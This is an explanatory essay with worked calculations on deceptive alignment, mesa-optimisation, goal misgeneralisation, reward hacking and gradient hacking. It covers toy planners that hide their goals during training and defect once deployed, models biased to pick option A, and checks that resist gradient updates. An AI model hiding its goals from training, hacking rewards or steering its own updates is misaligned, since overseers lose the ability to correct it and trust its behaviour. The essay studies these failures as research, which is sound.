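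With D deployment episodes, waiting earns D visits and going to B during training earns one, so waiting is better whenever D is above 1, however long training lasts. But if the robot values each episode at a fraction γ of the one before, waiting is worth γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, which exceeds the 1 it gets from going to B immediately only when γ is above about 0.68. A robot that cares only about the current episode goes straight to B and loses its goal at the first update.

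Hubinger and colleagues propose three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system's objective must extend across parameter updates. The system must have some model of the base objective and of the fact that training selects for it. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training ends or because of something the system does. All three conditions hold by assumption in the grid example.

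It also assumes a drastic penalty, since one wrong move replaces the whole goal. If each visit to B instead led to a replacement with probability q, a robot that always went to B would average 1 + (1 − q) + 3(1 − q)² visits. This is more than 3 if q is below 1/3, so the deceptive strategy would no longer be the best one. This matters because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, gradient descent changes a model only slightly in response to any single mistake.

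### A goal that consists of one number

*Simple experiments with deceptive alignment* (2023) replaces the all-or-nothing penalty with gradient descent. The task is to output a number y as close to zero as possible, and the system's goal is a single number θ:

base objective = y²

mesa-objective = (y − θ)², summed over all episodes

Both are costs, so lower is better. The system is aligned if θ is zero.

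Each episode has a new agent, which inherits θ from the previous agent. It outputs y = cθ and can choose only the coefficient c. If c = 1, it pursues its goal openly, and if c = 0, it outputs exactly what the base objective rewards, whatever its goal is.

After each training episode, gradient descent adjusts θ to reduce the base objective. With y = cθ the loss is c²θ², and its slope with respect to θ is 2c²θ. For a learning rate η, the update is therefore

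θ′ = θ − η × 2c²θ = θ(1 − 2ηc²)

If c = 0, θ never changes. Hubinger and colleagues had described this effect in words. They expected the objective of a purely deceptive system to "crystallise", because training is unlikely to change an objective that no longer affects the outputs.

Each agent's choice of c affects the goal of every later agent, so the post solves the problem by backward induction. The last agent has no successors, so it picks the best c for its own episode. The agent before it works out how its own choice would change θ, and therefore what the last agent would output. The calculation continues back to the first episode. Each agent judges all later outputs by its own current θ, not by its successors' θ. Every term in the calculation is proportional to θ², so the best c does not depend on the size of the goal.

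### Two runs of a hundred episodes

Both experiments start with θ = 0.8 and use a learning rate of 1 during training. One has 20 training episodes followed by 80 deployment episodes, in which the learning rate is zero. The other has 100 training episodes and no deployment.

With 20 training episodes, the first agent chose c = 0.03. Its output was therefore 0.024, and its base loss was about 0.0006, compared with 0.64 if it had output θ. The author had expected this near-deception but found it interesting that c did not start at exactly zero. The nonzero c slightly improved the agent's score during training, but it also changed the agent's goal a little and made its deployment result somewhat worse.

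Repeating the backward induction by hand shows that the planned coefficient rises from 0.03 to 0.11 by the last training episode, while θ falls only to about 0.72. In deployment c jumps to 1. The base loss then rises from about 0.007 in the last training episode to about 0.52 and stays there.

In the run with no deployment phase, the first agent chose c = 0.05, almost as cautious as before. The author had expected a greedier strategy, since an agent that never leaves training might as well output something close to θ at once, while θ is still intact, and become aligned soon afterwards. The goal θ did fall from 0.8 to 0.08, but this took the whole run.

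### Why slow concession pays when training never ends

A small output helps the agent more than it harms it, which explains why neither run starts at exactly zero. Raising c from zero lowers the agent's cost in the current episode by about 2cθ². The update then shrinks θ by a fraction 2ηc², so the harm to later episodes is proportional to c² and is smaller than the gain when c is small enough. When c is large and many episodes remain, the harm is much larger than the gain.

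Balancing the two effects over a long run with η = 1 gives a simple approximation. With n episodes left, including the current one,

c ≈ 1 / (2√n)

At n = 100 this is 0.05, the coefficient in the experiment. Each update then shrinks θ by a fraction 2c², or 1/(2n), so θ falls in proportion to √n. Starting from 0.8 with 100 episodes left, it reaches 0.08 with one left, as in the experiment. The output cθ stays near 0.04 until the last few episodes, so the plan in effect spreads a limited amount of disobedience evenly over the run.

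The greedy policy does badly partly because the learning rate is so high. With η = 1 and c = 1, the update factor is 1 − 2 = −1. The goal changes sign after every episode, from 0.8 to −0.8 and back. By the first agent's standards, every second output is then as far from θ as −θ is, at a cost of 4θ². The total costs, judged by the first agent's goal and in units of θ², are:

| Policy during training | 20 training, 80 deployment | 100 training |
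|---|---|---|
| Always output θ (c = 1) | 40 | 200 |
| Always output zero (c = 0) | 20 | 100 |
| Plan from backward induction | About 19 | About 90 |

The greedy policy's cost is only 40 because the number of flips happens to be even, which restores the original sign before deployment. With 21 training episodes and 79 deployment episodes, it would be 356.

Overshoot is only part of the explanation. At η = 0.1, θ shrinks by a fifth after each greedy output and never changes sign. Over 100 training episodes, the greedy policy's total loss is still about 93, which is lower than the loss from outputting zero but higher than the best plan's loss of about 71. The best opening coefficient is about 0.16 at η = 0.1, about 0.5 at η = 0.01 and 0.97 at η = 0.001. The greedy behaviour the author expected therefore appears only when learning is too slow to change the goal much within the run.

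This result complicates Hubinger and colleagues' third condition. They argued that a system that expected the threat of modification never to end would gain nothing from temporary obedience, and so would either always or never defect (switch to the mesa-objective). In the run with no deployment, the threat never ends, yet the agents still mostly obey. They do so because gradient descent changes the goal gradually, so obeying now preserves more of it for later agents to act on. The condition still holds for the grid robot, whose goal either survives intact or is lost entirely.

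### What the planner gets for free

The system in this toy unambiguously meets the definition of a mesa-optimiser, because it represents an objective explicitly and searches 401 values of c between −2 and 2 for the one that scores best. But the search is a short function in the program and was not learned in either run. Gradient descent changes only θ. The starting goal, the planner and the weight it gives to later episodes are all present from the start.

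The planner can also predict training perfectly, because it has the update rule, the learning rate for every episode and the exact point where training stops. *Simple experiments with deceptive alignment* calls the known stopping point unrealistic, because a real system would have to infer from a change in its inputs that training had ended. Hubinger and colleagues describe a race between the system learning the base objective and training adjusting the system's own goal. In the toy model, that learning is complete before the first episode. Planning also has no computational penalty in the toy model, whereas a deceptive network would have to use some of its computation to look for opportunities to defect.

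The fixed form of the policy also matters, because in a trained network gradient descent would adjust whatever determines c as well as θ. A simple version drops the planner and treats both as ordinary parameters of the loss c²θ². With very small steps, c² and θ² then fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant and the smaller one goes to zero. Starting from c = 1 and θ = 0.8, the goal θ vanishes and c settles at 0.6. Starting from c = 0.03 and θ = 0.8, training removes the small output c instead and leaves the goal at 0.799. The same training can therefore correct an openly misaligned system but make a nearly deceptive one fully deceptive. Hubinger and colleagues had warned of something similar, that an update after a defection might improve the system's planning instead of its goal.

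One suggested way to counter deception is to add a penalty on the size of θ. If the penalty is 0.01θ² and η = 1, θ shrinks by 2% per training episode even when c = 0, so deception no longer freezes the goal, and 20 episodes remove a third of it. But this remedy depends on knowing which parameter holds the goal and that zero is the right value for it.

Both toys therefore support the claim that a planner can do better by hiding its goal if it cares about the future, understands its training and has the wrong goal. Choosing outputs for their effect on later updates is also a simple kind of gradient hacking, though here the programmer built that ability into the planner. *trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer* does train a small neural network in a grid world, with mixed results across 20 random seeds.

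### Learned optimisation inside transformers

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) states that mesa-optimisation can happen whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that only predicts the next word. In 2019 there were few examples of mesa-optimisation, and Hubinger and colleagues thought the closest existing work was on meta-learning, in which researchers train a network on such varied tasks that it has to learn how to do each new one while doing it.

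The first detailed candidate came from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, can pick up a task from examples in their input without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. Von Oswald and colleagues investigated whether transformers do this by running an optimisation of their own.

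*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* studies transformers trained to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest case, each item is a list of numbers, and multiplying it by a matrix and adding some noise gives the next item. Each sequence has its own random matrix, so memorising one doesn't help, and the network has to infer the matrix from the items it has seen so far.

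The hypothesis is that the network fits a temporary linear model Φ, held in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) rather than in its parameters. The fit minimises

L(Φ) = ½ Σ |next item − Φ × item|²

where the sum covers all the consecutive pairs seen so far in the current sequence.

For example, suppose each item is a single number and the sequence so far is 2, −2, 2. This gives two pairs, 2 followed by −2 and −2 followed by 2. Starting from Φ = 0, the slope of L is 8, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1/8 gives Φ = −1. Applied to the latest item, this predicts −2. The same prediction can be computed as a weighted sum. The latest item is multiplied by each earlier item, and the product is used to weight whatever followed that earlier item. The weighted items add up to −16, and multiplying by the step size gives −2. A simplified attention layer,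 the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, computes this kind of sum.

Trained networks with one such layer matched the theory almost exactly. Their weights had the predicted pattern, and their error converged to that of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size and starting point. For deeper networks of simplified layers, 16 numbers per attention head were enough to describe 3,200 parameters. The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. In a seven-layer network, simple readouts of the activations predicted the next item better at each successive layer, as they should if the network improves its fit step by step. The network's error also fell with sequence length almost exactly as it would for seven steps of the theoretical algorithm.

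### Whether the inner objective differs from the training loss

The two objectives in these transformers are formally different functions. The training loss depends on the network's parameters and averages the prediction error over all sequences, while the inner objective depends on Φ and measures the fit to past items in one sequence. But they don't conflict on the training data. Von Oswald and colleagues show that the in-context algorithm amounts to finding the most probable rule given the items so far, which is a good way to predict the next item.

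Their tests on a different task come closer to a conflict. After training, they gave the networks ordinary regression problems, in which inputs and answers alternate (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on). The networks had learned to treat every consecutive pair as an example of the rule, so they fitted the false pair y₁ → x₂ as well as the true pair x₁ → y₁. In a problem with ten examples, nine of the nineteen pairs are false. The networks still improved as they saw more examples, but less than they could have, and their error rose briefly at the start. Adding a specially tuned separator between examples helped considerably.

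This is a real but modest case of an inner objective that suited the training data and is wrong elsewhere. The mistake concerns which data to fit, and the inner objective covers nothing beyond the next prediction. It does not meet the first of Hubinger and colleagues' conditions for deceptive alignment, because Φ exists only while the network processes one sequence, and nothing in the objective refers to later updates.

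Researchers dispute whether large language models work this way. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that earlier experiments used models trained specifically to learn in context, and that the hand-built weights in the theory did not resemble those of real language models. The first objection applies less to von Oswald and colleagues' later experiments, which used models trained only to predict the next item, although the sequences were still artificial. Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on natural text. The two methods changed the model's outputs in different ways, and how they compared varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

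Later work has mostly strengthened the theory. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that a transformer with several layers can carry out several steps of gradient descent from any starting point. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by a related method. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews earlier results, including a proof that the best possible simplified one-layer transformer for linear regression performs a single, suitably rescaled gradient step. Such proofs establish what a transformer can compute, or what would be optimal on a simple task, but they do not answer Shen and colleagues' question about models trained on ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that the phenomenon needed more study outside their controlled setting.

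### A trained network that plans

Networks trained to play Sokoban are a stronger candidate for the kind of mesa-optimiser in the toy models. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two groups examined networks of the same design, trained by trial and error without any built-in model of the game or planning procedure.

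Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers that could predict, from the network's activations for each square of the board, which direction the network would later push a box off that square. The predicted moves joined up into routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered these internal routes, the network's behaviour changed to match. This is good evidence of search, but it does not show whether the search has the right goal.

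*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identified 59 channels that store the planned routes, each a grid of activations covering the board. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for the other 37 channels. The network extends each route square by square and sends negative values back along it from an obstacle. When several routes compete, the strongest suppresses the others. The main components of this mechanism also appeared in four separately trained networks.

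Taufeeque and colleagues argue that von Oswald and colleagues' transformers optimise but do not act as agents, and present their network as the first agentic mesa-optimiser. They also report that its internal values differ from its reward. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the activations along a route do not reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route anyway, because that route connects a box to its target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers exploited this mechanism to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

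How much this counts as a second objective depends on what one includes in the objective. The stored values leave out the cost of steps, but the way the search runs restores most of it. Taufeeque and colleagues say the channels encode a learned value function that differs from the usual kind in several ways, and they describe its departure from the training reward as benign. The network's search is still directed at putting the boxes on the targets, which training rewarded. In the toy models, by contrast, the inner goal is a different corner or number, and the planner takes account of how training will change it. Neither Sokoban study found anything like this. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimise any goal.

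## Proxies that are accurate only where they were learned

In *Simple experiments with deceptive alignment*, the programmer wrote the wrong goal into the planner. A system can also learn a wrong goal from too narrow a range of examples.

### A straight line fitted to part of a sine wave

The earlier example of a straight line fitted to part of sin x gives exact numbers when the range of the search varies. This calculation is new, with no published source, and anyone can check it by hand. The true value of an option x is again sin x, but the learner now sees it for x between 0 and 1 and fits a line through the origin, y = mx. The slope with the smallest average squared error is

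m = ∫ x sin x dx / ∫ x² dx = 3(sin 1 − cos 1) ≈ 0.904

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Within that range the line is never wrong by more than 0.062.

A search now uses the line to pick the best x between 0 and some limit b. The line always rises, so the search always picks b itself:

| Limit b | Line's prediction at b | True value at b | Best true value in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
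| π/2 ≈ 1.57 | 1.42 | 1 | 1 |
| π − 1 ≈ 2.14 | 1.93 | 0.84 | 1 |
| π ≈ 3.14 | 2.84 | 0 | 1 |
| 3π/2 ≈ 4.71 | 4.26 | −1 | 1 |

Widening the search helps at first. The sine rises until π/2, so the chosen point gets better even though the line increasingly overestimates it. Past π/2 the chosen point gets worse. By 2.14 it is no better than the point at the edge of the training range, and at 3π/2 the sine is at its minimum. The line's prediction keeps rising, so anyone who watched only that would see steady improvement.

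The sine then rises again, so a limit of 5π/2 happens to give a true value of 1. The true value averages 0 over many large limits, the same as for a random choice.

More samples between 0 and 1 would not help, because the line already has the best slope for that range. A more flexible model may help, but in this example it moves the failure further from the data without removing it. With a cubic term, the best fit is about 0.998x − 0.158x³, and its error on the training range is at most about 0.001. This curve peaks near x = 1.45, where the true value is 0.993, so a search to the right stops close to the true maximum however wide it is. To the left, the curve eventually climbs without limit. A search from −π to π picks −π, where the cubic predicts 1.75 and the true value is 0.

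Testing the straight line at one point outside its training range can reveal a failure that many tests inside the range would miss. At x = π, the line is wrong by 2.84, about 46 times its largest error on the training range.

### A learned loss in a grid world

A forum user tried to train a treacherous mesa-optimiser in 2022, and the resulting network fails in a similar way. Its agent starts at (0, 0) on a grid and is supposed to climb while staying near the diagonal y = x. The true loss is the squared distance from the diagonal, minus the height y. Training episodes end when the agent reaches y = 5, and the toy's rules place the agent beyond human control from y = 6 upwards.

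The user built two agents. The simpler one looks one step ahead, learns from an explicit reward and follows the diagonal to (10, 10). The other plans up to 12 steps ahead, discounting each step by a factor of 0.9, and judges its plans with a learned model of the loss. The user also gave this second agent a perfect model of the grid, including where human control ends and how gradient descent changes the agent's parameters.

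In the original run, the planning agent kept to the diagonal until it was out of reach, then left it and went up. Its learned loss was very different from the true one, especially far from the training data, most of which lay near the diagonal. The formula for the true loss suggests why data from there are of little use for learning it. On the diagonal, the distance term is zero and the loss is just −y, so a model that predicts −y everywhere fits every point there perfectly. The penalty for leaving the diagonal appears only in samples taken off it.

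The learned loss doesn't explain everything the agent did. It seemed to favour moving up and left, yet the agent never moved left, even after human control ended. The user did not know why.

The user later found a bug that let the planner change the loss model as well as its behaviour when it was lowering its loss in imagined futures. It could therefore improve its score by making the loss fit whatever it already did. With the bug fixed, the agent was more often aligned. Of 20 runs with different random seeds, 7 were plainly unaligned or failed to climb far, 2 were deceptive (less so than the original run), 6 were mostly aligned and 5 were almost fully aligned.

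Two deceptive runs out of 20 show that the behaviour is possible in this set-up, but little more. The group of 7 mixes agents with a wrong goal and agents that were merely bad at climbing. One reader of the code noticed that even the simpler agent sometimes went straight up, depending on the seed. The user guessed that training had not quite converged. If so, some of the 7 failures may be unrelated to the learned loss. Another reader found it hard to infer anything from the results, because they could not tell which parts were learned and which were hard-coded, or why the user had not chosen a standard model. That complaint is fair, since the programmer supplied the planning and the knowledge of human control, and only the errors in the loss model clearly came from training.

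Agents that play Atari games have exploited learned rewards without any built-in knowledge of their training. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with one such game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function gave credit at the top of the ladder, where the agent was close to real reward but had not yet earned it. Completing the level ends the game, but the agent could collect the ladder's credit repeatedly, so it stayed at the top indefinitely. The cause is a little different from the sine example, because this reward function treated a step towards the goal as the goal itself.

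### A coin at the end of every level

A system can also learn a proxy when its reward is entirely correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard demonstration, in which agents were trained by reinforcement learning on a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

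The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, so they could not succeed by memorising a few layouts. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation.

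To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is pursuing some goal, or that it reacts to what is in front of it by fixed rules. They define goal misgeneralisation as low reward combined with a better fit for the goal explanation. They tested the method on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path came from a goal-directed agent when the path led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when the path wandered at random after a change of starting point. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they had to judge the goal from behaviour.

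They found similar results in other games. Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys, and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents collected every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

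### What the CoinRun agent learned

The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow, and the two learned different versions of "reach the end". Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's estimates on 950 images and found them much higher near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. Describing this as "the agent's goal" hides the fact that the critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to go right.

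Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its results. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. This would make sense if the network does not represent the coin, because a misplaced coin would then not register as unusual.

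That finding may not hold for every CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed it somewhat less often, even when trained only with coins at the end, so the coin seems to have influenced them at least slightly.

Neither result shows that the agent searches internally. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimisation, and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it. For example, an agent that always runs right does not need to compare options. The researcher who thought they had written that statement later said that the question was one of definition, and that an agent that reliably solves mazes could reasonably be called an optimiser even without explicit search. The original statement still holds under the definition given by Hubinger and colleagues.

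### How many exceptions training needs

The 100,000 levels in CoinRun varied in almost every respect except the coin's position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents became far more likely to go for it, and raising that share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Mazes needed more variety, because agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it.

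*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why including a few training levels where the proxy fails may not prevent an agent from learning it. The paper calls a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can lead to a substantially worse result on the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α in average return. If training stops once average return is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this agent. With 1% distinguishing levels, the loss is at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum cannot rule out this agent.

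The theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar lemma, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent with the wrong one. Whether misgeneralisation occurs depends on which solution the network and training method favour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid-world games, varying the share of training levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy between 0.001% and 10%. Agents trained on a fixed mixture pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

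Their proposed remedy is to use an adversary to find levels with high regret and train the agent on them. Regret is the difference between the best achievable return on a level and the agent's return. If the agent ignores cheese that is away from the corner, levels with cheese elsewhere have high regret and become more common in training. In the sine example, an adversary that could set the search limit would choose 3π/2, where searching with the straight line gives a regret of 2, the largest possible.

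With a perfect adversary, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. The practical versions fall short of this but usually beat the fixed mixture:

| Training method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | Samples levels at their original rates | Needs about 1–10% distinguishing levels |
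| Replay | Trains again on high-regret levels it has already sampled | Works at 1% in the cheese-in-the-corner game |
| Replay with editing, exact regret | Also makes altered copies of those levels | Works at every nonzero share tested, in all three games |
| Replay with editing, estimated regret | Same, but guesses the best return from past attempts | Does worse than the fixed mixture in the keys-and-chests game |

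The last row shows how much the method depends on accurately estimating the best achievable return. In the keys-and-chests game, agents rarely got high returns on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimate was poor and misled the adversary. The main versions of the method also cannot find distinguishing levels if the original mixture contains none. A variant that could create such levels by editing existing ones prevented misgeneralisation even when their starting share was zero.

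All of this assumes that designers can generate levels that separate the two goals and that the reward is correct on those levels. For cheese in a maze, both conditions are easy to meet. In a real application, a proxy may fail in situations that nobody thought to simulate, or where nobody is sure what the reward should be.

If people can read the learned policy, they may spot the problem before deployment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a chain of simple tests on nearby squares, which people can read directly, unlike the CoinRun networks. When the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, the tree solved that one layout, but it was clear from the tree that it had not captured the general goal. A new tree trained on randomised layouts solved those too and was still readable.

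### Which stand-in an agent picks up

Training can leave open which of two features an agent will follow, as with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, in 89% of 102 trials.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up with over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, traces that preference to agents that detect the goal through one particular colour channel of the image. The choice of channel is arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed can change the preference.

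In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some in one stage and others in two stages with different goals, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Although training had never required a choice between objects, the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, and shape usually mattered more than colour. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Goals from the first stage also continued to influence agents after the second.

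Their explanation treats the value of an object as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal to a fixed level, and more noticeable features get a larger share of the increase. In the simplest version, the shares are proportional to the square of each feature's salience. Suppose shape is twice as salient as colour, all values start at zero, and the fixed level is 1. These numbers are only for illustration:

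| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a black cross |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Red | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Black | 0 | 0.04 |

After the first stage, the agent prefers a blue cross (0.80) to a red ring (0.20). In the second stage, the black cross already has a value of 0.80 because of its shape, so only 0.20 remains to be shared and black gets 0.04. The agent would therefore choose a red ring over a black one, even though its most recent goal was black.

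Brown and Young fitted a fuller version, in which training on one feature can also change the value of another. It used 57 parameters shared across 298 agents. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for little of the variation. They trained each agent with only one random seed, and used the same network design, training method and kind of maze throughout. The arbitrary colour preferences in the follow-up are a reason to test more seeds before trusting such predictions elsewhere.

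### Multiple-choice answers that are always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always at option A. The reward was always accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

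Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, got about 67% right after training on shuffled answers. After training on the biased set, it chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, but larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate after the same biased training. Size alone did not determine which models were vulnerable, since Llama 3.1-8B was not among the smallest tested.

Some models still worked out the right answer but then chose A. For Qwen2.5-3B, a language model judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in about 66% of cases, and a stricter check of the final number found it in 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but both figures are far higher than those for the same model after unbiased training. Unlike the CoinRun agent that had no trace of the coin, these models could still compute the answer the designers wanted, but their choices no longer depended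 on it.

The bias toward answering A also appeared on other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, the average share of A answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 27% to 77%. The biased model had learned to choose option A because of its position, with no sign that it favoured harmful answers. On a single prompt that offered a harmful option and an honest one, it chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B.

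Mishra and colleagues then gave the biased models 200 more training steps on shuffled answers. This brought some models close to normal on the mathematics questions but worked less well on subjects outside the training set, where two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time. The set of 50 questions is small, but the gap is large enough that testing only on the retraining task could miss a bias that remains on other subjects.

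## Whether part of a network can resist being trained

Nothing in Mishra and colleagues' results suggests that their models acted to keep the habit of choosing option A. It would be more worrying if part of a network could steer the training meant to correct it. In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger (2019) used the title term to describe a deceptively aligned mesa-optimiser that deliberately acts to make gradient descent update it in a particular way.

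### A check that fails when the goal changes

Hubinger's main example is a model that checks whether its own objective still meets some criterion and performs terribly if it does not. Gradient descent computes the effect of changing each parameter while the others stay fixed, so if any change to the objective triggers the failure, the gradient opposes that change. Training would probably remove the check if the model were actually failing, but the strategy depends on never reaching that point. Hubinger called the result a ridge in the loss landscape and thought it would be enough to protect the objective, since gradient descent is local and the model does not have to move any minimum.

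He was most concerned about a developer who can detect deceptive reasoning but can look for it only once, after training. A deceptive model with this information could steer its updates towards a successor that behaves the same way automatically, without any deceptive reasoning for the developer to find. He proposed inspecting the model throughout training.

Several readers doubted that the check would survive. One pointed out that the gradient keeps pushing the objective towards the threshold, so steps of non-negligible size will eventually cross it and trigger the failure. Another asked why gradient descent would not remove the check.

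A small calculation, new and with no published version, shows what happens when gradient descent can change the check too. It uses two parameters:

L(θ, c) = θ² + c²(θ − 1)²

Here θ is the model's goal. The first term is a base objective that favours θ = 0, and the second is a check of strength c that penalises any departure from θ = 1. If c is fixed at 10, the best value of θ is c²/(1 + c²), or about 0.99, so the check protects the goal almost perfectly. But if c is also trained, its slope is 2c(θ − 1)², which is positive whenever θ differs from 1. The first term always pulls θ slightly below 1, so training reduces c. As c shrinks, θ moves further from 1, which makes c shrink faster. With very small steps, θ falls to 0.5 after about 15 units of time if c starts at 3, about 1,300 if it starts at 10, and about 100,000 if it starts at 30.

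The check only delays the correction, although the delay could outlast a training run. It also makes the valley around θ = 0.99 very steep, so at c = 10 plain gradient descent needs a step size below about 0.01. With a slightly larger step size, θ swings more and more widely, the loss jumps, and the updates reduce c until the swings die down.

A sudden check, with no penalty until θ crosses a threshold, fails for a different reason. The penalty does not affect the slope before the threshold, so it does not stop θ from crossing.

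One reader of the post had already tried something similar with handwritten digits. They trained a network to misread one digit as another while keeping the gradients on those two digits at zero, hoping that later training on correct labels would not remove the error. It did, though the reader had not tried very hard to prevent this.

### A fixed landscape and three ways to end up somewhere bad

In 2021 Leo Gao, who had tried to build a gradient hacker by hand, pointed out that the model in Hubinger's example cannot reshape the loss landscape. In ordinary supervised training, the loss is a fixed function of all the parameters, with the training data built in. Changing the weights moves the model to a different point on the same landscape, so any ridge it encounters was there before training began.

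Gao did not conclude that gradient hacking is impossible. He argued that a network containing a gradient hacker must fall into one of three cases:

| Case | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Training settles at a minimum of the base loss that also suits the mesa-objective | A minimum with a loss of 0.1, where the model does something dangerous 1% of the time, although another minimum has a loss of zero |
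| Nonconvergent | Some weakness of the optimiser keeps the model away from any minimum | A region where progress is so slow that training ends first |
| Nonstationary | The loss itself changes during training | A model writes jokes that people repost, and its developers later train it on them |

Even a network at a global minimum of the training loss may not be safe. Gao imagined a digit classifier that works perfectly but carries out a harmful plan if an input contains the solution to a famous unsolved factoring problem. No training image contains the solution, so the loss is the same with or without the plan. He suspected that very bad minima are rare in practice because local minima become rarer in high dimensions, but he said he had no rigorous argument for this.

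Gao still allowed for a kind of reshaping by defining a partial loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of some parameters while the rest, called the agent parameters, stay fixed. In the calculation above, c is the agent parameter, and changing it changes the partial landscape for θ. At c = 10, that landscape is a narrow valley near 1, and at c = 0 it is a broad valley centred on 0. But gradient descent also moves c, and he found that this drift undid his attempts to keep an agent stable.

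*Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* places less emphasis on minima. Its definition requires only that a model use knowledge the training algorithm lacks to influence the algorithm's path, even if the effect later fades. At a saddle point, for example, a small push could determine which direction the search takes. According to the post, a model probably can't create new local optima as Hubinger described, but a temporary effect could last until the model is deployed or capable enough to misbehave in other ways.

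### The 2020 hills as a partial landscape

The landscape in *Tessellating Hills* is fixed, but its partial landscape for x₀, the loss as a function of x₀ alone, changes with the sixteen side coordinates. It is a straight downward slope while they are all zero and has hills once they have grown.

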